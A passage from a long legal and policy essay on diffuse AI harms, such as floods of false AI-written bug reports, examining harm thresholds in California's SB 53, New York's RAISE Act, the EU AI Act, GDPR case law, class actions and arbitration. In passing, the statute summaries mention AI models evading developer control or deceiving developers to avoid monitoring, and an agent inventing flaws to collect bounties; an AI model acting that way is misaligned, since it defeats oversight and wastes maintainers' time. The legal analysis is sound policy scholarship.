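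A company can cause an unfair injury even when its users do the damage. Qchex let people create and send cheques on its website without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' money. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Qchex had caused substantial injury. Banks repaid many of the victims, but the judges took into account the time and trouble of getting the money back. Lost time can therefore count, at least when it comes with a loss of money. Under the FTC's letter, emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so annoyance seldom counts.

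### Data protection without a minimum

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because somebody broke its rules, and non-material damage can include emotional harm. The leading case on small losses is *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess the political leanings of the country's residents so that it could sell addresses for targeted advertising. It inferred that one man strongly favoured a certain party. The company never passed this on, but he was offended and upset, and claimed €1,000 in compensation.

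The Austrian appeal court rejected the claim because, under national law, hurt feelings had to reach a "threshold of seriousness". The country's Supreme Court was inclined to refuse compensation only for completely negligible upset. The CJEU rejected any such threshold, partly because judges in different countries would set it at different levels. It also held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, and that a claimant must also prove damage and a causal link between the two. The law firm DAC Beachcroft emphasised that damages under the regulation compensate the victim and do not punish the company. A comment in EU Law Live agreed with critics that the judges could have been much clearer about what non-material damage is.

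Later rulings have partly clarified what counts as damage. In December 2023, after a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency put the personal data of more than six million people online, the CJEU held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage, but that the national court must check that the fear is well founded. In January 2024, it considered a case in which staff at a German electronics shop had given a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within half an hour. It held that the customer had no claim if nobody had read the papers, because the risk of misuse was then purely hypothetical. In October 2024, in a case about Bulgaria's company register, it ruled that a temporary loss of control over personal data can be enough, without further tangible consequences, if the claimant shows that they really suffered damage, "however minimal". In September 2025, it accepted that annoyance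 can also qualify if the claimant proves that they felt it and that the infringement caused it.

These rulings remove the minimum size for a harm, but claimants must still prove their loss, which costs about as much for a small loss as for a large one. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak in which strangers had collected the data of about six million German Facebook users. It held that losing control of the data was damage in itself and suggested about €100 as adequate compensation. If every affected user claimed that sum, the total would be about €600 million, but a lawyer would charge much more than €100 to prove one user's loss.

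## Harm thresholds in AI laws

The GDPR has no minimum size of harm, but most AI-specific laws do. American legislators have set theirs as a number of deaths or dollars, while the European Union has preferred words such as "significant" and "serious". The false bug reports are a useful test of both approaches because each report costs only $30 to check, but together they take up 252,000 hours a year, worth about $10.1 million.

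### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done one of three things:

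1. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The bug reports in the example fall far short of a billion dollars. At $30 each, it would take more than 33 million reports to pass that amount, about a hundred times as many as in the example. A volunteer's hour also probably doesn't count as property. The statute covers "tangible or intangible property", which might include the wages a company pays its staff to check reports, but a volunteer's unpaid time is hard to fit under that phrase.

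A much lower figure would still leave most of the reports out, because they do not come from a single incident. SB 53 does not define "incident" on its own. If one AI agent sent 100,000 false reports in a weekend, costing the recipients $3 million, a court might call that one incident. Thousands of people each sending a few reports over a year would not be one incident on any ordinary reading. This condition can exclude very large total harms. Rao and Reiley estimated that email spam cost Americans almost $20 billion a year, twenty times California's threshold, though each message cost its reader only a few cents.

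The statute's list of covered conduct is a further obstacle. An unsupervised agent that invents flaws to collect rewards might be committing something like theft by false pretences, which is on the list, but in the earlier example the wrongly paid rewards came to only $168,000 a year. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form is at least arguably overseeing the chatbot. The law also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so reports written with an older or smaller model do not count.

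Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and some of these need not involve large harm. A loss of control over a model counts if it injures even one person. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. California's legislators therefore set no minimum scale for bodily injury or warning signs of catastrophe but kept one for financial harm, so 252,000 lost hours cannot qualify even though one broken arm can.

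### The same definition in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses California's definition, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Lowering the number of victims from 100 to 50 makes no difference to the volunteers, because their loss involves no deaths or injuries.

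As in California, a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property. Without that rule, an embarrassing failure that cut the value of a $100 billion company by 2% would have exceeded the billion-dollar threshold. Such losses are also often diffuse, since they can fall on millions of people through their pension funds, and they are much easier to measure than a volunteer's time.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same threshold and also takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan for managing catastrophic risk and the law's other transparency rules, so they will have no reason to count the false bug reports its chatbot has written.

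In all three states, a member of the public can report a critical safety incident but must explain why it qualifies. A maintainer with a hundred false reports could not explain why they qualify. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The threshold could change. New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any updates it recommends to the law, and an Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. California's yearly review is narrower and does not specifically include the definition of catastrophic risk. Its Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which decide whom the law covers.

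### "Significant harm" in the EU AI Act

Some harm thresholds in the EU's AI Act of 2024 have no number. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to a person or a group. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

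A diffuse harm has a better chance of meeting the threshold in the EU AI Act. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time". The European Commission has also published guidelines on how to judge whether harm is significant. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists the main considerations, which include cumulative effects, scale and intensity, how long the harm lasts, and whether it can be reversed.

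Harm can accumulate within one person's life or across many people. A volunteer who loses 126 hours a year, 45 minutes at a time, has suffered the kind of accumulated harm that Recital 29 describes. Scanlon rejects adding up one minute from each of a million people. The words "group of persons" in Article 5 and the guidelines' reference to scale suggest that a regulator may add up losses in this way, but they leave unclear whether ten million losses of €1 are a significant harm to the group when no member has lost anything significant.

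Article 5 of the AI Act may let a regulator add up small harms across many people, but many diffuse harms will never get that far, because the ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour, which is measured person by person. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists this distortion as one of four conditions that must all hold, and defines it as a substantially reduced ability to make an informed decision, beyond minor or negligible effects. When a system affects a group, authorities normally look at the group's average member. Suppose an app uses a hidden trick to keep ten million people online for one extra minute a day. The total is about 167,000 hours a day, but the average user's judgment is barely impaired, so the ban probably does not apply.

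Most of the false bug reports do not meet another condition, the use of a manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission considers that a generative system that incidentally makes things up may not be using such a technique, particularly if its provider has warned users about its limits and built in safeguards. But a firm that set an AI system to send invented reports to thousands of projects, hoping that some would pay, would be deliberately deceiving maintainers into work they would otherwise have refused. The combined harm to the maintainers might then count as significant.

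### Serious incidents and systemic risks

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents.

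Lost volunteer time fits none of the four categories. An overloaded public office comes closer, because the definition sets no minimum size for a breach of fundamental rights. If AI-generated claims delay a court for years, the delay may violate the claimants' right to a hearing within a reasonable time. But a chatbot that writes a claim at the claimant's request has not malfunctioned, and ten thousand ordinary claims would be hard to call an incident.

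The definition of "systemic risk" looks more promising, since it does not depend on any one victim or event. It covers risks that can spread at scale and that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. A small model that runs on a laptop can write a plausible false bug report, so a company could reasonably argue that the risk of such reports is not specific to its best model.

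The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society. A company could decide that overloaded public services are one of these risks, but the code does not name them.

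The cyber category also leaves out part of the effect that a model's ability to find flaws has on software projects. This ability helps attackers, but it also produces the valid reports that wore out curl's maintainers in 2026. Companies that assess cyber offence estimate how much damage attackers could do with their models, so they do not count the maintainers' overtime.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

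The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept the three thresholds but changed the rules around them. The rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Reports of serious incidents involving these systems will therefore arrive later.

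An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product. The amendments narrowed that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. They expressly exclude systems that serve only user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. Faults in these systems are likely to waste a little time for many people, so the change makes the high-risk rules slightly less likely to cover small harms spread over many people.

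The amendments also added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since December 2, 2026. Neither requires a threshold of harm or a count of victims, because legislators regarded the material itself as gravely harmful. A provider breaks the rule by marketing a system intended to generate such material, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using its system.

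Legislators could use the same technique against floods by naming a type of tool, such as software sold for sending invented bug reports in bulk. The technique would be harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot, because asking for a bug report is legitimate, and the report does harm only if it is false or if too many arrive at once.

### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bases some duties on the number of people a service reaches. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the systemic risks of its service every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The size of each user's loss matters only once a company has this duty, when it considers how severe and how probable each risk is. If 45 million users each lost one minute, the total would be 750,000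 hours, about three times the time lost to the false bug reports.

A threshold based on user numbers has a different weakness. A hundred platforms with a million users each reach a hundred million users between them, but none has to assess its risks. A code-hosting site below the threshold is also exempt, however much its maintainers lose. On larger platforms, the risks a company must assess include illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. A false but lawful bug report fits none of these categories well. The threshold can even burden volunteers' own organisations. The Commission has designated Wikipedia a very large platform, so the charity that runs it has to assess the risks of a site that volunteers write and police.

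The Digital Services Act has one rule aimed at large volumes of submissions. Platforms must warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, then suspend the handling of their submissions if they continue. When deciding whether to suspend someone, platforms must consider both the number of unfounded submissions and their share of the sender's total. The rule adds up one sender's submissions over time, so it does little when thousands of people send one or two each. It also protects only the platform's own handling of notices and complaints, not a software maintainer who receives false bug reports through the platform.

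The table applies each law to the 336,000 false reports.

| Law | Unit of account | Does it reach the false reports? | What would bring them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | One incident | No. They cost about 1% of $1 billion, over many incidents | One campaign about a hundred times as costly, by an AI system acting alone, if lost time counted as property |
| AI Act, significant harm | One person or a group, possibly over time | Mostly no, because few senders use deceptive techniques | A deliberate campaign to deceive maintainers |
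| AI Act, serious incident | One incident | No | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| AI Act, systemic risk | The EU market or society | Probably not, because small models can write them too | Evidence that the flood depends on the most advanced models |
| Digital Services Act | One service | Not below 45 million users, and doubtful above | A very large platform and a link to one of the listed risks |

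### Lu on harms that build up unseen

Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, finds similar gaps in American, European and Japanese law. Lu argues that AI harms are often small and invisible, so they can build up across millions of people without regulators noticing. Lu sorts them into four types: lost privacy, weakened autonomy, reduced equality and impaired safety. A lack of accountability and systems that outsiders cannot inspect turn minor harms into serious ones by making them hard to detect and correct. On Lu's reading, existing laws either miss some types of harm or ignore how they accumulate.

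The state laws leave out lost time and do not add up separate incidents. The AI Act has the same problem to a lesser degree, because Article 5 allows for accumulated harm. But Lu's four types have no obvious place for a volunteer's lost evenings. The harm is also hidden in a different way, because every maintainer notices the 45 minutes but nobody can see the total.

Lu proposes that companies assess the combined effect of small harms, that individuals get more rights over AI systems that affect them, and that companies disclose harms. Individual rights would help least with the bug reports, because people with little at stake seldom use the rights they have. Disclosure would address the missing total, but a chatbot company knows only how many reports its users asked for, not how long recipients spent checking them, so a useful figure would need data from the recipients too.

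### The case for high thresholds

A duty to report every harm could overwhelm regulators, who have limited time. If developers had to report each false bug report as an incident, one state office would receive 336,000 incident reports a year. At 45 minutes each, the office would spend as long reading them as the maintainers spent on the false bug reports. As with tiny lawsuits, this is a reason not to handle the harms one at a time. It hardly applies to one yearly total from each company, since an official could read those totals in an afternoon.

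High thresholds also make duties clearer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a rule works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. A developer can work out what would help someone build a chemical weapon and test its model for that. It is much less clear what a developer should do about "too many bug reports", which depends on how many people send them and how many volunteers are free to read them. The paper sorts AI harms into six categories, such as bias and security threats. Congestion is not one of them, though the paper does not claim that its list is complete. The state laws are also only partly clear, because their numbers are exact but a developer still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

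Legislators would mainly answer that they were trying to prevent catastrophes. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a wish not to burden smaller companies. Kolt supports this priority, arguing that people habitually neglect improbable disasters and that cost-benefit analysis should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Expected losses alone would not justify this priority, because a rare catastrophe can have the same expected loss as a steady stream of false reports. The better reasons are that nobody can compensate the dead and that there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

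A catastrophe law can still benefit from a record of small harms, which can serve as early warnings. Kolt's example is the programming forum Stack Overflow, which banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable, were often wrong and arrived faster than anyone could vet them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to begin with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. But the state's yearly summaries will cover only critical safety incidents, so they will give legislators no evidence about diffuse harm, however much occurs.

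Defenders of high thresholds can also point out that other laws still apply. New York's RAISE Act leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place, and the FTC can already treat a small harm to many consumers as substantial. That is a fair point, but those laws help only if someone uses them. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 315 gives harmed people a right to sue under it. A maintainer who has lost $5,040 would need a claim under another law and a lawyer willing to bring it.

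## Class actions and other collective claims

Few lawyers would take a $5,040 claim, and nobody would sue over a single report that cost $30 to check. Like the sender of a report, a person considering a lawsuit goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. With an even chance of winning, the $30 claim is worth $15, which may not cover the court's filing fee, so it is a negative-value claim. Larger claims can also have negative value if they are expensive to prove. A $50,000 loss is not worth a lawsuit if experts would charge $80,000 to examine the AI model that caused it.

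Combining claims changes the result because it spreads the costs of one lawsuit over all of them. Suppose one case could cover all 336,000 false reports at a cost of $1 million, with an even chance of winning $10.1 million. The expected winnings would be about $5 million. A lawyer who paid the costs and took a quarter of any winnings would expect to receive about $1.26 million, just enough to make the case worth taking.

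The best-known statement of this argument comes from Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, in *Carnegie v. Household International* (Posner, 2004). The lawsuit was on behalf of 17 million people who had borrowed against their expected tax refunds, often at annual interest rates above 100%. They claimed that the firm preparing their tax returns had concealed its own financial interest in the loans. A settlement that another judge had rejected would have paid each borrower at most $15 or $30, depending on how many loans they had taken. The lender and the tax firm argued that a case with millions of claimants was unmanageable. Posner replied that the alternative to a class action was "not 17 million individual suits, but zero individual suits", since "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

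### The steps of a US class action

In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. In federal courts, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four conditions:

1. The class is too large for its members to join the case individually.
2. Its members share questions of law or fact.
3. The claims of the people who sue are typical of the others' claims.
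4. Those people will protect the interests of the whole class.

A class that wants money must usually meet two more conditions, according to OpenJurist's text of *28 USC Appendix Rule 23*. The shared questions must predominate over individual ones, and a class action must be better than the other available ways of settling the dispute. A case against a phone company that adds the same unlawful fee to every bill raises one main question, but a case may raise thousands if a company's salespeople each told customers something different. The judge decides whether the group meets the conditions, a step called certification.

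Once a court certifies a class, the case usually ends in a settlement, even if the claims are doubtful, because certification increases the amount the company could lose. A company with a 10% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $100 million, but its managers may pay more than that to settle and avoid the risk of bankruptcy.

The court then has to notify the members. Rule 23 requires the best notice practicable, including individual notice to everyone whom the lawyers can identify with reasonable effort (NCLC, *FRCP 23 2018 Amendments Redline*, 2019). Members stay in the class unless they opt out, which leaves them free to sue alone. This default solves much of the problem that Olson described, because it includes victims who would never organise themselves.

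The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* warns that class members seldom take part in the case, so the people acting for them may put their own interests ahead of the class's. Klerman, writing about Posner's class-action opinions, describes a "reverse auction", in which a company facing several rival class actions settles with whichever lawyers will accept the least, and that settlement then bars the other cases.

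Judges must therefore check that a settlement is fair. Posner's court had rejected the first deal in the tax-refund case because it suspected collusion between the companies and the borrowers' lawyers. The companies had offered $25 million to settle every claim, enough to pay $15 to about one borrower in ten.

A settlement fund may be sufficient only because most people never claim their share. In 2019 the FTC reported that, in the median consumer class action it studied, 9% of the people who received notice filed a claim. A settlement can avoid low claim rates by paying people automatically, but only if the company knows who they are and how to pay them.

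When each person's share is worth less than the cost of sending it, courts have allowed the money to go to charities whose work is related to the claim. This is called *cy pres*, from the French for "as near as possible". Google once agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a privacy case on behalf of about 129 million people, or less than seven cents each before legal costs. The money left after those costs was to go to organisations working on internet privacy. Such payments give companies some reason to behave better, but the victims receive no money. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without ruling on the charity payments, because it was unclear whether the claimants had suffered an injury that a federal court could consider.

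### Who has standing

To have standing in federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The leading case on class actions began when a car dealer ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez that wrongly flagged him as possibly being on a government list of suspected terrorists. The credit agency TransUnion had attached similar alerts to thousands of other people's files. Howe reports in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that a jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million.

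In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only some of the 8,185 class members could recover damages for the false alerts. TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, which the Court considered a concrete harm. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it during the period covered by the lawsuit. Congress had given consumers a right to sue, but the majority held that they could not recover damages for a breach of the law without a concrete injury. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority was treating TransUnion's conduct as too insignificant for a lawsuit, although Congress had decided otherwise.

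Standing depends more on the kind of injury than on its size. A person who has lost a dollar can have standing, while someone with a false terrorist alert in a private file may not. Among AI's diffuse harms, lost time has a better chance of qualifying as an injury than lost trust. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that receiving one unwanted text message can be a concrete injury. A forum reader who has gradually become more suspicious of other people's posts would find it much harder to identify an injury.

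Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) predicted that the ruling would make it harder to certify classes whose members had suffered only a "bare" violation. Lawyers may now have to sort the injured members from the uninjured, which can cost more than small claims are worth. The requirement does not bind state courts, so some of these cases can go there instead.

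### Arbitration clauses

A company can also prevent class actions by contract. Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for a phone service that advertised free phones, then had to pay $30.22 in sales tax on them. Their contract sent disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge, and required customers to bring claims individually. California's courts refused to enforce such clauses when a company with more bargaining power was accused of cheating many customers out of small sums.

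The Supreme Court's *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011) struck down California's rule, again by five votes to four. The majority held that the rule conflicted with a 1925 federal law that makes arbitration agreements enforceable. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that arbitration is valuable because it is quick and informal, and that class procedures would make it slow and formal. The average consumer arbitration took six months. None of the 283 class arbitrations that the main American arbitration body had opened by September 2009 had produced a final award on the merits.

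The justices also disagreed about whether anyone would pursue a claim for $30.22. AT&T's contract promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer. Scalia thought this was enough incentive. Justice Stephen Breyer answered that AT&T could avoid paying the $7,500 by refunding the $30.22 to anyone who complained. If a company overcharged a million customers by that amount and one in a thousand asked for a refund, it would pay back about $30,000 and keep about $30.2 million. Individual arbitration can therefore fully compensate everyone who complains while giving the company almost no reason to stop overcharging.

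Some lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, because companies often have to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 of its couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before an arbitrator had looked at any claim. AI may make this tactic easier by reducing the work of writing each claim, as it does for bug reports. But the couriers had contracts and a lawyer to organise them, which victims of a diffuse harm often lack.

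Arbitration clauses normally bind only the people who agreed to them, so they matter a great deal to a chatbot's customers and less to a volunteer who receives what the chatbot wrote. The volunteer's difficulty is showing that the company owed a legal duty to a stranger.

### Statutory damages and ruinous totals

Legislators can make small claims worth bringing by fixing a sum for each violation, which the victim receives without proving the size of the loss. These statutory damages also help when a loss is hard to measure. An American who receives certain illegal automated calls can claim $500 per call, even though each call may have wasted only a few seconds.

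Fixed damages can add up to an absurd total when a court multiplies them by a large number of violations. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

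The restaurant chain White Castle required its workers to scan their fingers to see their pay records and use its computers. In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that its liability to as many as 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The judges said trial courts could probably award less, and invited the legislature to reconsider the law.

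Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation against that person, who can recover only once. With one payment each, 9,500 workers would receive $9.5 million for negligence or $47.5 million for recklessness. Illinois kept the sum per violation but now counts violations per person instead of per scan, which reduced the maximum by more than 99%.

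The amendment does not limit the number of people who can claim. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs, could not afford to pay everyone in the classes that sued it. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave class members a 23% stake in the company's value instead of cash, so the people whose privacy it violated now benefit if the business succeeds.

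A cap on the total can cause the opposite problem. A federal law on electronic payments sets damages of $100 to $1,000 in an individual lawsuit but limits what a class can recover, partly according to the defendant's net worth. When a small company failed to post a fee notice on its cash machines, the cap left less than $4 for each class member. Posner's court let the class action go ahead because hardly anyone would sue alone for $100, and suggested that the money could go to a consumer charity.

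### How AI changes class actions

Recent legal scholarship describes two opposing effects of AI on class actions. One is that a single system can replace many people's separate decisions, which gives the victims something in common. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of managers had made those decisions at their own discretion. If one program had ranked all the women, experts could have tested it for bias, and the result would have been relevant to every claim. Tenants have made a similar argument about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many competing landlords. The landlords reply that each of them decided whether to follow the recommendation.

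The other effect is that AI can treat each customer differently where a company used to treat everyone alike. If a bank's website gives all customers the same misleading sentence, a court can judge the sentence once. A chatbot may give each customer different advice, and may even answer the same customer's question differently the next time. A judge might have to read thousands of conversations to find out who was misled. But chatbots do not always make class actions harder, because human salespeople also vary what they tell customers.

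Lawmakers can influence which effect prevails by deciding whom to hold liable. Users apply an AI tool in different ways, but everyone harmed by a defect in its design has a complaint about the same decisions. Holding the developer liable instead of the users therefore helps a class meet the test of common questions. Lawmakers can also make using a tool unlawful regardless of the outcome. In Massachusetts, a job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over an AI-scored video interview, which he said amounted to an illegal lie detector test. On that theory, every applicant who took the test has a claim, and the court need not ask who would have got the job.

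Some harms from AI can be proved only for a group. Suppose a fair hiring program would have rejected 1,000 minority applicants, but a biased one rejected 1,200. The biased program wrongly rejected about 200 people, and it may be impossible to say which. If each lost $3,000, a court could set total damages at $600,000 and give all 1,200 an equal share of $500. The employer would pay for the harm it did, but those 200 would get only a sixth of their loss, and the other 1,000 would get money they were not owed. Judges have been reluctant to award damages in this way.

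In other cases, no individual has a valid claim but the group seems to have one. Removing one obscure novel from a language model's training data would probably leave the model just as good, so the novel's author could not show that the developer had profited from it. Removing every such novel might make the model impossible to sell. This resembles Parfit's Harmless Torturers, except that a single actor takes a little from each of many people. American class-action law generally starts from valid individual claims, so legislators or inventive judges would have to create a claim that belongs to the group.

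### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest class settlement over AI so far came from a 2024 lawsuit by Andrea Bartz and two other authors against Anthropic over its use of books to train its Claude chatbot. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was not illegal but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2026 another judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 per book, AP (2026) reported. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, ten times the typical share in the FTC's study. The second judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

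A loss of $3,000 is not tiny, but few authors could afford to sue an AI company over it. A collective claim was possible because one company had done the copying and had downloaded the books from known pirate collections whose catalogues listed them. The authors also did not have to prove how many sales each had lost, because American copyright law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the possible total ran from about $360 million to $72 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

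The settlement covers only books with a timely copyright registration, because the law reserves statutory damages for those. Authors who never registered got nothing from it, although the pirate sites may have harmed them just as much. Chang argues in a New York University law journal note that most AI copyright classes that seek actual damages instead cannot meet the certification requirements, because each author's lost sales would be a separate question and some authors might have no concrete injury.

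Lou (2026) argues in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* that such agreements also help by sparing an AI company from negotiating with many separate owners and by putting a visible price on the use of a work. That price could matter in later cases, because a judge deciding whether copying was "fair use" asks whether it harms a potential market for the work, and a settlement may help to prove that such a market exists. But $3,000 is weak evidence of what a licence for training would cost, since Anthropic was paying for having pirated the books.

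### Collective claims in Britain and the European Union

British law allows one person to sue for others who have the "same interest", without asking them first. Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, tried to use this rule to sue Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012, and suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

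The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). It held that the data protection law of the time gave compensation for financial loss or distress, not for a breach alone. A court would therefore have had to find out what had happened to each user, which Lloyd had deliberately avoided. The judges suggested that he could first have sought a ruling that Google had broken the law, and individuals could then have claimed for their losses. But the first stage would have produced no money to pay its costs, and each later claim might have been too small to be worth bringing.

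Parliament has removed this obstacle for competition law. Since 2015 a specialist tribunal has been able to award damages to a whole class without assessing each member's loss. The users in Lloyd would have had a much better chance under such a rule, even though their individual losses would have been no easier to prove.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, rather than individual victims, sue a business that has broken any of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Each country decides whether consumers must join a claim for compensation or are included unless they object, though consumers who live in another country must always join. Where consumers must join, few will do so over a few euros, for the same reason that few would sue alone.

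The directive does not fix a sum per victim, and its preamble warns against punitive damages. When an organisation seeks compensation under the GDPR, each person it represents must still have suffered actual damage. The directive is more useful for stopping a practice, since an organisation can ask for an order without proving that any consumer lost anything. This helps with diffuse harms, whose victims often cannot show what they lost.

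### Could flooded volunteers form a class?

The 2,000 projects that receive false bug reports would easily meet some of the conditions. There are too many of them to sue together in the ordinary way, and they have all lost time to the same kind of text. Lost time may well be a concrete injury, so their claims might not fail for lack of standing. Most have no contract with the senders, so arbitration clauses would rarely apply.

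The first difficulty is whom to sue. If each sender submitted ten reports a year, 33,600 people wrote the 336,000 reports, many under names that don't identify them. Each person caused about $300 of loss, spread over several projects. A class action combines the claims of many victims, but it works best against a few defendants. Rule 23 also allows a lawsuit against a class of defendants, but each sender could still argue that they had acted in good faith, as Stenberg thought many of the people who sent reports to curl had.

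Suing a chatbot company would solve the problem of numbers. Suppose, as before, that people wrote 40% of the reports with its product. Questions about its safeguards would then be common to every project. But the volunteers would have to show that the company owed them a duty. American negligence law generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and a volunteer's lost evening is at best a financial loss. The company could also argue that it had only answered its users' requests, and that the projects had invited reports from strangers.

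Proof would also be difficult, because few senders disclose which tool they used. The company's own records might identify some of its reports, though searching them would raise privacy concerns. Otherwise, a court would have to award each project 40% of its loss, or about $2,016 a year, without knowing which reports came from the company's chatbot. Judges have resisted such proportional awards in other cases, and the harm from delay cannot be divided by share.

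People waiting for a decision from a public office have a clearer defendant. Applicants whose cases are overdue can ask a court to order the office to decide them, and they share the question of whether it has missed its legal deadline. In 2018 an American judge ordered the immigration service to decide asylum seekers' requests for work permits within 30 days, after a class of them sued over delays. Such an order helps the applicants, but the overloaded office must hire more staff or take them from other work, while the people and companies responsible for the extra requests bear none of the burden.

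No American statute sets damages for a worthless bug report. If Congress copied the $500 it set for illegal calls, the senders in the example would owe $168 million, almost 17 times the cost of checking their reports. Damages of $30 per report would match that cost, but each sender would owe so little that a lawyer would again need a defendant who had sent thousands. Either amount would also discourage people from reporting a flaw when they are not certain it is real. Congress could limit the claim to senders who knew that a report was false or sent reports in bulk without reading them, but the volunteers would then have to prove what each sender knew.

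## Public nuisance and interference with computer systems

A class action combines claims that individuals already have, so it is little help when no individual has a good claim. Public nuisance law instead covers unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to use a road or to breathe reasonably clean air. A state's attorney general can sue over a public nuisance without proving what each resident lost.

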